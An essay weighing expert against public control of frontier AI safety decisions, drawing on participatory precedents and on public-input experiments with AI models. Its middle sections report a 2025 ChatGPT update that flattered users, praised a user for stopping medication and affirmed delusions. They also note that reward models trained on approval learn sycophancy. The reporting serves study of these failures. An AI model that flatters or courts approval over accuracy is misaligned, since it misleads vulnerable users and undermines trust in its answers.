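Companies produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Stanford's AI Index. So the people who know these models best often work for the companies that develop them. Schuett and colleagues note that AI companies employ many safety researchers and have more resources than other research institutions. Much of the work on how a model could lead to harm is also not public.

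Excluding company experts from safety decisions would lose a lot of knowledge, but relying on them alone means trusting people whose employers gain from releasing models. In the Pew surveys, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Company employees may know about good safety work that academics can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain et al., 2025) reports that the two groups had similar opinions of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the academics were not simply more distrustful of every institution.

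Experts inside a company can also give honest advice and be overruled, as when OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in 2025 despite its testers' misgivings. Outside evaluators are easier to trust if they have access to enough information. A test of the finished model can show what it does when asked to attack a network, but not whether staff found a worse problem during training or how managers responded to it.

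On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to what employees have. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and co-author Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese diplomat and former digital minister, welcome the pledges as a start. But they object that the companies would still engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so the findings could not reassure a rival company or government.

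This objection is serious because access alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. A developer's own employees already have the same access, but they normally can't publish what they see or stop a release. An evaluator who could lose a contract over an unfavorable report is in a similar position. None of the twelve companies in Stelling's comparison had promised not to interfere with outside findings. The new pledges would be much more useful if someone other than the developer chose and paid the evaluators, and if the evaluators could publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

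### What the companies' own employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September, according to Landemore and Tang.

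The statement's signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They say that society "may need the option to buy time", but do not ask for an immediate slowdown. Landemore and Tang and ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstate this when they describe the statement as a call for an international slowdown. Some signatories did go further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down, because nobody is willing to stop alone.

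The statement is evidence that working for an AI company doesn't prevent people from warning about its products. But it is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so most employees didn't have to defy their bosses to do so. A slowdown that applied to everyone would also hurt a leading company much less than slowing down alone, and might even protect its lead.

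### Does disagreement strengthen the public's claim to decide?

One argument is that if experts disagree, there is no expert verdict to defer to, so the public should decide. To extend Estlund's comparison, a patient whose surgeons disagree still has to choose, but the disagreement doesn't make the patient better at medicine. If disagreement automatically gave the public the power to decide, anyone who expected to win a public vote would have a reason to manufacture disagreement.

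On the other hand, disagreement among experts often makes the question even harder for lay people, who can't follow the technical dispute. A specialist can read two analyses of a failed test and notice that one relied on a faulty setup, while a lay person may judge by how confident the experts sound. But executives and officials also have to choose between experts, and an executive may have a financial interest in the answer, which lay people can notice more easily than a faulty setup.

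Lay people don't always have to decide which side is right. Suppose the 20% and 0.12% estimates were about the danger of releasing one particular model, and that the public had chosen to withhold any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that the worried experts are right would calculate:

(0.05 × 20%) + (0.95 × 0.12%) ≈ 1.1%

This is above the limit, so the developer should withhold the model, even though the sceptics are probably right. However, a few very pessimistic experts can determine the result under this method, and a rival company could pay experts to give pessimistic estimates. Someone still has to check whether an extreme estimate is well supported by evidence, and specialists are better at that than non-specialists.

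The kind of disagreement therefore matters more than the amount. If experts disagree about whether a model can break into a defended network, they should run a better test before anyone votes. If they still disagree after examining the same evidence, the public has a much stronger claim to decide who bears the burden of proof, because more study by experts may not settle the question before someone has to act.

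## What happened when the public shared control of other risky technologies

One argument for leaving safety decisions to specialists is that giving lay people real power would make the decisions worse. There is little direct evidence about this for advanced AI, but governments have involved the public in decisions about toxic waste, genetic engineering and drinking water for decades. Nuclear weapons provide little evidence because the public has hardly ever shared control of them.

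### Hundreds of environmental decisions

In the 1990s, American agencies increasingly invited residents, companies and campaign groups to help make environmental decisions. Science advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that this was moving the agency away from good science. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2000, published in a journal in 2002), Beierle looked for evidence of this in written accounts of such decisions.

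Researchers screened more than 1,800 case studies and kept 239. Each had to describe an American decision since 1970, involve citizens and not only the regulated companies, and give enough detail to score. Most concerned a single place, such as a polluted site or a park. The researchers scored each case on questions such as whether the decision cost less than the likely alternative, whether some participants gained without others losing, and whether participants added information or ideas. They left out any score that was only an informed guess.

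Of the 172 cases with enough information for an overall score, 117 (68%) scored high and 24 (14%) scored low. More demanding forms of participation did better:

| Type of process | Outcome of high quality | Strong technical resources |
|---|---|---|
| Public meetings | 52% | 39% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 63% | 66% |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 69% | 85% |
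| Negotiation or mediation | 81% | 92% |

However, the people in negotiations were typically professional representatives of organised groups. Beierle had information on participants' technical background in 112 cases, and the participants mostly lacked one in only 17 of them (15%). The study is therefore much better evidence about including outsiders than about including lay people.

The scoring was also generous. Of the 172 overall scores, 72 depended on a single question. One of the questions was whether participants or the case's author thought the decision was better, and none covered whether fewer people later fell ill.

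Beierle checked whether authors had favoured successes by looking at cases they had picked to illustrate success or failure, or had been closely involved in. Of these cases, 73% scored high, compared with 68% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But this check can't detect failures that nobody wrote about.

Two of Beierle's cases show how much the process can matter. At the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey, the EPA tightly controlled the agenda of public meetings, and residents, who had little technical help, contributed almost nothing. At Fernald, a nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a citizens' committee spent two years working out where to put the waste and how much remaining risk to accept. Some of its members were experts, and it also hired consultants. The Department of Energy credited the committee's plan with saving more than $2 billion.

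Newig, Jager and colleagues chose cases more systematically in *Learning in participatory environmental governance* (2019). They found more than 2,000 environmental decisions in texts published up to 2014, judged that 639 were described in enough detail, and drew 307 of these at random. Three people scored each one. A decision scored −4 if it came close to the worst achievable result for the environment, 0 if it changed nothing compared with business as usual, and 4 if it came close to the best achievable result.

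Decisions protected the environment more when participants had more power to shape them. With other features of the process held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in participants' power was associated with a modest increase in environmental protection, about 0.2 standard deviations. Decisions tended to use more local knowledge and new ideas when discussion was structured, with methods such as professional facilitation. For a given amount of structure, decisions tended to use less local knowledge and fewer new ideas when there was more communication.

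In 2023 the team published an analysis of 305 cases, also from 22 Western democracies. Participants' power was again the most stable predictor of strong environmental protection, even after the researchers allowed for the goals of the agency in charge. More intensive communication predicted better protection of nature but not of human health, and human health is the closer comparison for AI safety.

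The participants' own environmental views also strongly predicted the result, as one would expect if sharing power moves decisions towards what participants want. The score measures only how well a decision protects the environment, so closing every factory in a valley would score well even if it were unwise.

Even a random sample of published cases reflects bias in which cases get published. Agencies may also share power mainly where agreement is easy. The two bodies of research still make it hard to argue that public participation usually ruins decisions, but they don't show how well lay people handle a new and possibly catastrophic danger.

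### Cambridge and genetic engineering

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. There were Nobel prizewinners on both sides of the debate, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local newspaper. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council later extended the moratorium.

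The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had not chosen scientists because they were the ones in dispute, and he thought most people who understood the subject would already have fixed views. He also decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members.

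Sullivan instead chose residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital and a public health nurse. One member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, so the board had some relevant expertise, although no one on it did biological research.

The board could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval. It could also request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' safety committees. Its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation.

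In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported that the board had concluded that neither the risks nor the benefits were properly known. The board based its safety system on the new guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, and added precautions.

The most important addition required scientists doing experiments in P3 laboratories, which have the second-highest of four levels of physical containment, to use a strain of bacterium that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The idea came from a University of Michigan study. Cambridge's rules also put laboratory technicians on the committees that reviewed the research and required specific safety training for the workers, according to the National Library of Medicine.

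Scientists on both sides of the dispute over the research praised the board. *DNA, Eventually* quotes the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, telling Dalton that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. His only reservation was that the rule about bacteria was stricter than P3 work needed. Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, answered that the rule added caution without much trouble for researchers.

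The council adopted the recommendations unanimously in February. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, it also created a five-member committee to oversee the work. The committee still exists.

The process delayed researchers by about seven months. Harvard lost little, because its new laboratory would not have been ready anyway, but some laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were waiting to start. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue that the city's strict rules unexpectedly helped anchor the industry there, though the two leading universities nearby must have helped too.

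It is harder to say whether the extra rules made anyone safer. No known public health crisis has resulted from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else, including places with weaker rules. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on the early research, says the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and ignored bioterrorism. A lay board can easily miss a danger like this if none of its witnesses raises it.

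### Cumbria after Chernobyl

In Cumbria, in north-west England, official scientists kept control and paid too little attention to people who knew the land. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills. British ministers first said the fallout posed no risk to health. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, expecting the ban to last about three weeks. In July it extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

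The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and traced what had gone wrong. Scientists had expected the caesium to bind to the soil, where grass could not absorb it. This happens in clay soils, but much of the Cumbrian upland has acid, peaty soil. There the grass could still absorb the caesium, and the sheep kept ingesting the caesium as they grazed.

The farmers did not know this chemistry either, but they knew hill farming. Officials suggested keeping lambs longer in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner. Farmers knew that the valley grass would run out, which would harm later breeding. When an official suggested feeding the sheep straw, farmers replied that the sheep wouldn't eat it.

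Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a clay that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. They fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts of the clay. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would become less healthy in an enclosure, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason, without acknowledging that the farmers had been right.

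Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Officials answered that the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later accepted that about half of the caesium came from older sources, including weapons tests and the Sellafield fire.

If the farmers had shared control, the government could probably have avoided the bentonite experiment and some useless advice. The farmers would not have corrected the three-week forecast, because that needed a scientist who understood upland soils. So the officials' biggest failing was that they lacked the right technical expertise, and they made it worse by sounding certain.

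### Experience-based expertise and general opinion

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans used Wynne's work in a 2002 article about who should contribute to technical decisions. They called the Cumbrian farmers experience-based experts, meaning people who know a subject through long practice rather than formal training. They disliked the phrase "lay expertise" because the farmers were worth hearing for their expertise on sheep. A London accountant who had never kept sheep had no similar claim to influence the experiment.

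Collins and Evans separated the technical part of a decision from the political part. In their view, contributing to the technical part requires expertise, though not a formal qualification, and every citizen has a right to take part in the political part. They also described interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its specialists without being able to do their work. Members of the Cambridge board may have acquired some of this expertise while hearing 75 hours of testimony.

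Wynne objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted which question needed answering. Officials in Cumbria defined the problem as how long the caesium would last, then looked for people who could answer that. The farmers also wanted to know why the authorities had sounded so certain, whether anyone had measured the hills properly before Chernobyl, and who would pay for their losses. Wynne argued that the public should decide which questions matter, and that technical expertise gives nobody the right to decide this for everyone else.

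This objection is strongest against letting experts alone decide which parts of an issue are technical. In Cambridge, Sullivan asked the board whether the research might harm public health within the city. The scope of that question made it easy to concentrate on leaks and overlook the risk that someone would deliberately use the technique to cause harm elsewhere. The objection doesn't make everyone's opinion about soil equally good, and Wynne didn't claim that it did.

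### Calgary's fluoride

In 1989 and again in 1998, voters in Calgary, Canada, approved adding fluoride to the city's drinking water to reduce tooth decay. In February 2011 the city council voted 10–3 to end fluoridation without asking voters again. One reason was the cost of new equipment, about C$6 million. The city stopped adding fluoride in May.

Lindsay McLaren, a public health researcher at the University of Calgary, and her colleagues compared the teeth of children aged about seven in Calgary and Edmonton, a city in the same province that kept its fluoride. By 2013–14, decay in baby teeth had increased in both cities, but more in Calgary. Critics pointed out that decay in Calgary had already been rising before 2011.

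McLaren's team surveyed seven-year-olds' teeth again in 2018–19, when most children that age had been born after Calgary ended fluoridation. The team found decay in the baby teeth of 64.8% of children in Calgary and 55.1% in Edmonton. The gap had grown since 2011, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children. Results for permanent teeth were less clear, because seven-year-olds have not had them for long. If fluoride explains the whole gap, about one in ten of the Calgary children had tooth decay because the city ended fluoridation.

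In October 2021, 62% of voters supported bringing fluoride back. The council agreed, and fluoridation resumed in June 2025.

In Calgary, lay people both made a mistake and corrected it. Politicians without dental training removed a measure that dentists recommended, and the public later voted to reverse that decision. By then, voters had several years of local evidence to consider.

The correction still came too late for children who had grown up without fluoride in their water. Evidence from a survey of children's teeth also did not settle the whole dispute, because some opponents think a city should not put a health treatment in everyone's water even if it works.

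### Which conditions hold for AI

Public involvement worked best when participants had time, good evidence and real influence over the decision, and when someone could measure its results and revise it. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The Cambridge board took about five months to review the research, which was paused during that time. The city could enforce the pause because the experiments needed special laboratories inside its borders. A government could similarly delay an unreleased AI model, but if a board takes five months to judge a model already in use, the developer may have replaced it by then. Because AI develops quickly, the power to impose a pause matters more than it would for a slower technology.

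Public control is harder when a technology's effects are worldwide. During the debate in Cambridge, the councillor Barbara Ackermann warned that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. But the people who lived closest to a possible leak in Cambridge at least had a say through their own council. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, the victims may live in a country that had no part in approving the model, even if the public elsewhere decided fairly.

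A worldwide release also leaves no comparison group like Edmonton. Developers could create one by releasing a system in stages, but this works much better for common failures than for rare disasters. If 100 hospitals try an AI system for a year, a failure that happens once in every ten hospital-years should appear about ten times, but one that happens once in every 10,000 hospital-years has only about a 1% chance of appearing.

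The Cambridge board could ask for laboratory plans and question scientists on both sides. Secrecy makes this harder for AI, but a government could let a public board read confidential evidence and question a developer's staff in private. Without that access, the board would be more like the residents at Lipari than the committee at Fernald.

People have experience-based expertise in many ordinary uses of AI. A translator, for example, can notice that a fluent translation is wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of a catastrophe caused by AI, so the case for giving the public a say over catastrophic risks is that it has a right to decide what risks to accept.

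But the lack of precedent does not automatically favour specialists. The Cambridge board also faced a danger that nobody had experienced, and it responded by adding a fairly cheap safety margin to rules that experts had written. This approach is less useful when the only effective precaution is expensive, or when nobody knows which precaution would work. The board was also lucky that the worst fears proved wrong, because it could not have recalled a dangerous organism once it spread.

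Specialists can also rely too heavily on what they already know when they face something new, as the scientists in Cumbria did when they applied results from clay soil to peat. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake by assuming that a model will behave in a busy hospital as it did in a test. Hospital staff can point out differences that the evaluators missed, but it usually still takes a specialist to work out how those differences affect the model.

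## How public input has changed AI systems

The best evidence on whether public input makes an AI system less accurate comes from a few experiments and one well-known accident, since the toxic waste and fluoride cases can't show this.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their chest pain is serious. They might press thumbs-up because the answer calmed them down, which shows that one answer pleased one person. They might compare two answers and vote for the one that looks better, but the vote only ranks those two answers. Or they might have agreed beforehand, with several hundred other people, that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure and send the user to a doctor. All three are public input, but the company learns how people want a chatbot to behave only from the agreed principle.

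### Quick reactions: ChatGPT in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another user said the model insisted they were a messenger from God after an hour's conversation.

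OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of its April update partly to training. In the last stage of training, a model writes responses, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, is safe, appeals to users, and fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

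For example, suppose an honest reply scores 8 points on the main signal and 5 on the clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on the clicks.

| Weight given to clicks | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | Honesty |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Honesty |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattery |

The users behave in exactly the same way in all three rows. Only the weight changes, and the company chooses the weight.

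The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from click data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that ignored clicks would lose useful information.

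OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it.

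The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against an unease it couldn't measure. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check because, like the new training signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. If a more flattering model pleases 99 people and encourages the hundredth to stop taking a medicine, its approval rating still goes up.

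OpenAI watched early use of the update over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Users helped cause the fault, but they also helped expose it. OpenAI monitored user feedback that weekend, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it thanked the people who had spoken up. A public complaint about a dangerous answer contains much more information than a click, because other people can read the answer and see what is wrong with it. OpenAI has since looked for ways to use this kind of information. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to read users' responses in real conversations, to detect that a model has misbehaved and work out how. This method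 treats a user's reaction as a reason to investigate, and doesn't reward the model for pleasing the user.

OpenAI decided whether to turn clicks into a reward, how much they should count, and whether to release the result, so the public did not control any of this. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who pressed thumbs-up were not voting for a more flattering ChatGPT, and most probably did not know that their clicks could produce one. The episode is good evidence against training a model to win approval, but much weaker evidence of what people would choose if someone explained the options and let them decide.

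OpenAI promised to treat faults such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release and to give more weight to testers' impressions. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Votes between two answers

The best-known public ranking of AI models is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a question and gets answers from two models that the site picks. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't influence it.

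Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should beat it in about 64% of contests, and one rated 20 points above should win about 53%. A model can therefore rank several places higher than a rival and still lose to it almost half the time.

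Hiding the names doesn't help voters check the answers. People who ask whether two medicines are safe together usually don't know, so they can tell which answer is clearer but may not notice if it is wrong.

Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 of its votes that had a clear winner, covering 116 models, to find which features of an answer were associated with votes. It examined formatting, length and language together because longer answers are also likely to contain more lists and bold text. The use of bold type and the variety of vocabulary had the most stable links with how people voted.

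These links don't prove that the voters were shallow, because a writer who understands a problem may also find it easier to pick out the main points in bold. When Arena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the order of the models changed, but the adjustment could not show whether style had misled voters or was a sign of quality. A better test would be to show people the same content with and without the formatting.

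Accuracy is harder to study because someone has to check the answers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) used an AI model to score the factual accuracy of answers from Arena's published votes. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was between different answers from the same model. So even an accurate leaderboard would be a weak guide to whether a particular answer was correct. Some of the variation could also come from mistakes by the AI scorer.

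*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that voting rewards answers that seem helpful and does little to enforce correctness, honesty or safety. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic experiment with a similar result. The researchers tested preference models, which learn from people's choices to predict which answer a person would like better. The test used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The models often rated a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake above a more accurate one that contradicted it.

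This matters beyond leaderboards because companies train their systems on such predictions. People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so a reward model trained on earlier human choices scores the answers instead. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on millions of judgements can learn sycophancy from them.

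Companies can also exploit the way a ranking works. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. On average, the top score will be about 15 points too high, even though no voter did anything wrong. Arena also showed companies' closed models more often than open ones, which gave those companies more data about what its visitors like. A company can use such data to improve its ranking without making its model better at other work.

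Votes are most useful for things a voter can judge directly. A hospital choosing a chatbot could ask patients which explanations they understood, but it would need a pharmacist to check which ones gave the right dose.

### A constitution written by 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to help write a model constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe that the result was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. They went from public opinion to a constitution in five steps:

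1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because including them had caused problems with the data in a trial run.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a website called Polis. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
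3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. They ranked these by how much support each had across different groups of voters, and kept the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

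The ranking in the fourth step was designed to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Software divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and two statements each have 86% support overall:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Score |
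|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Statement B | 95% | 68% | 0.65 |

The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so statement A would go into the constitution and statement B would not.

The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models. It put more emphasis on being objective and impartial, and on making answers easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

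The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. In this kind of training, an AI model compares possible responses against the principles, and its choices become the reward. The two models then took the same tests:

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
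| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Training on the public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's knowledge or mathematical ability. The model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which asks questions that the information given can't answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, possibly because of the principle about disabilities.

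The harmlessness result is less reassuring. Paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent overall, but report that the 22-point gap in favour of Anthropic's constitution was just large enough to be statistically significant. The gap is small: raters would pick the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53 times out of 100. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but the text and the method both fit harmlessness. If the row does measure harmlessness, the model trained with public input may have been slightly less safe.

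The models also behaved differently on disputed subjects. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model was also more likely to decline to give an opinion on political questions. People who ask for objectivity may want a model that explains the facts but withholds political opinions, and its explanation of the Moon landing was more useful as a source of facts than the other model's refusal.

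### What the researchers decided

The public supplied the principles, but the researchers made many choices that affected the result. They stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95, and they thought a similar document was less likely to cause problems in training. They wrote the 21 statements that the first voters saw, and based seven of them on Anthropic's principles. They gave every principle equal weight, although participants probably cared about some far more than others.

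Some of the removed statements expressed real preferences, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. The researchers left that one out because a chatbot has no way to report anything, and new principles would not give it one. This reason is technically sound, but it means the public could choose only among things a constitution can change.

The biggest gap is that participants approved each principle separately, so they never said what a model should do when principles conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Safety decisions are often entirely about such trade-offs, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge they left to the model.

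*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring system partly answers this objection, because a statement needed support in both groups. But it protects only people who vote differently enough to form a group of their own. If 3% of participants in each group depend on a screen reader and oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.94.

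Landemore cites the experiment as proof that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The result on bias supports her, but "better" is too broad, given the results on harmlessness and the narrow range of the tests. Her complaint that Anthropic did not build on the experiment is better supported. The company consulted a few outside experts on its January 2026 constitution, but not the public. It clearly had the means to ask the public, since in 2025 it had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week.

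*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries developing their own AI models write constitutions with their citizens and keep revising them. It argues that such a project would have a democratic legitimacy that a private company can't claim. Regular revision would help with the problem of trade-offs, because people could see how a principle worked in practice before voting on it again. However, a government can also ignore the parts of a consultation it dislikes.

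### What OpenAI adopted and declined

Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 questions that a user might ask, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

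OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most often about political material, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure probably overstates the Model Spec's popularity. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules. A model with that training could match people's preferences even where the written rule is vague. OpenAI also chose the questions, and different ones might have changed the figure.

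Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by hand and partly with AI. A person reading the participants' explanations noticed that they would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a technology vendor's summary of the study, gives three of the outcomes, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports the change on political content.

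| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political material tailored to particular people | Declined | It could enable political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | It fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more work on safeguards |

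The reason for declining tailored political material is good. A participant may find one persuasive letter to one voter harmless, but the danger comes from someone sending a million different letters, which the examples couldn't show. OpenAI noted that its study asked people to judge each case separately, without weighing such wider effects.

But OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass targeting to the participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. Many might have changed their minds, which would have given the refusal public support. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have learned that the disagreement was about values rather than missing information. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the changes it adopted were the ones they had in mind.

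On Arnstein's ladder, this was consultation, because OpenAI kept control of every decision. The study also didn't retrain a model and compare it with an unchanged one, so it provides no direct evidence about reliability.

### Asking people for their criteria

In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and three colleagues at OpenAI went back to the same group's answers. In the original study, participants had also rated possible criteria for a good response to each question, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. *CoVal* turned these into scoring guides for 986 questions, with about 15,000 criteria in total. A shorter version kept up to four popular and compatible criteria for each question.

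When people had to state what they wanted, they often asked for accuracy. In the short guide, the criteria for answering a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy were to cite evidence from real trials and set out arguments on both sides. For a request about adopting a child using forged documents and bribes, the criteria were to refuse, explain the legal risks and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. Unlike a click, such criteria can distinguish an honest answer from a flattering one, so they give flattery no advantage.

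To test the guides, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new responses to 140 of the questions. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The guides matched the group's combined ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons. This difference makes sense if individuals disagree, because no single score can match them all.

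OpenAI also used the guides to score five versions of its models. An internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest, so these participants were not, on the whole, asking for a model with fewer limits.

A high score still doesn't prove that an answer is good. One guide was for a parent who wanted to talk to a child about their beliefs on being gay. It required the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would welcome this requirement and many others would object, and factual accuracy doesn't settle that disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short guides tend to reflect the dominant views in the group. They present the scores as a way to find and discuss disagreements, and they did not use them to train a new model in the study.

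### Reliability, and the decisions nobody handed over

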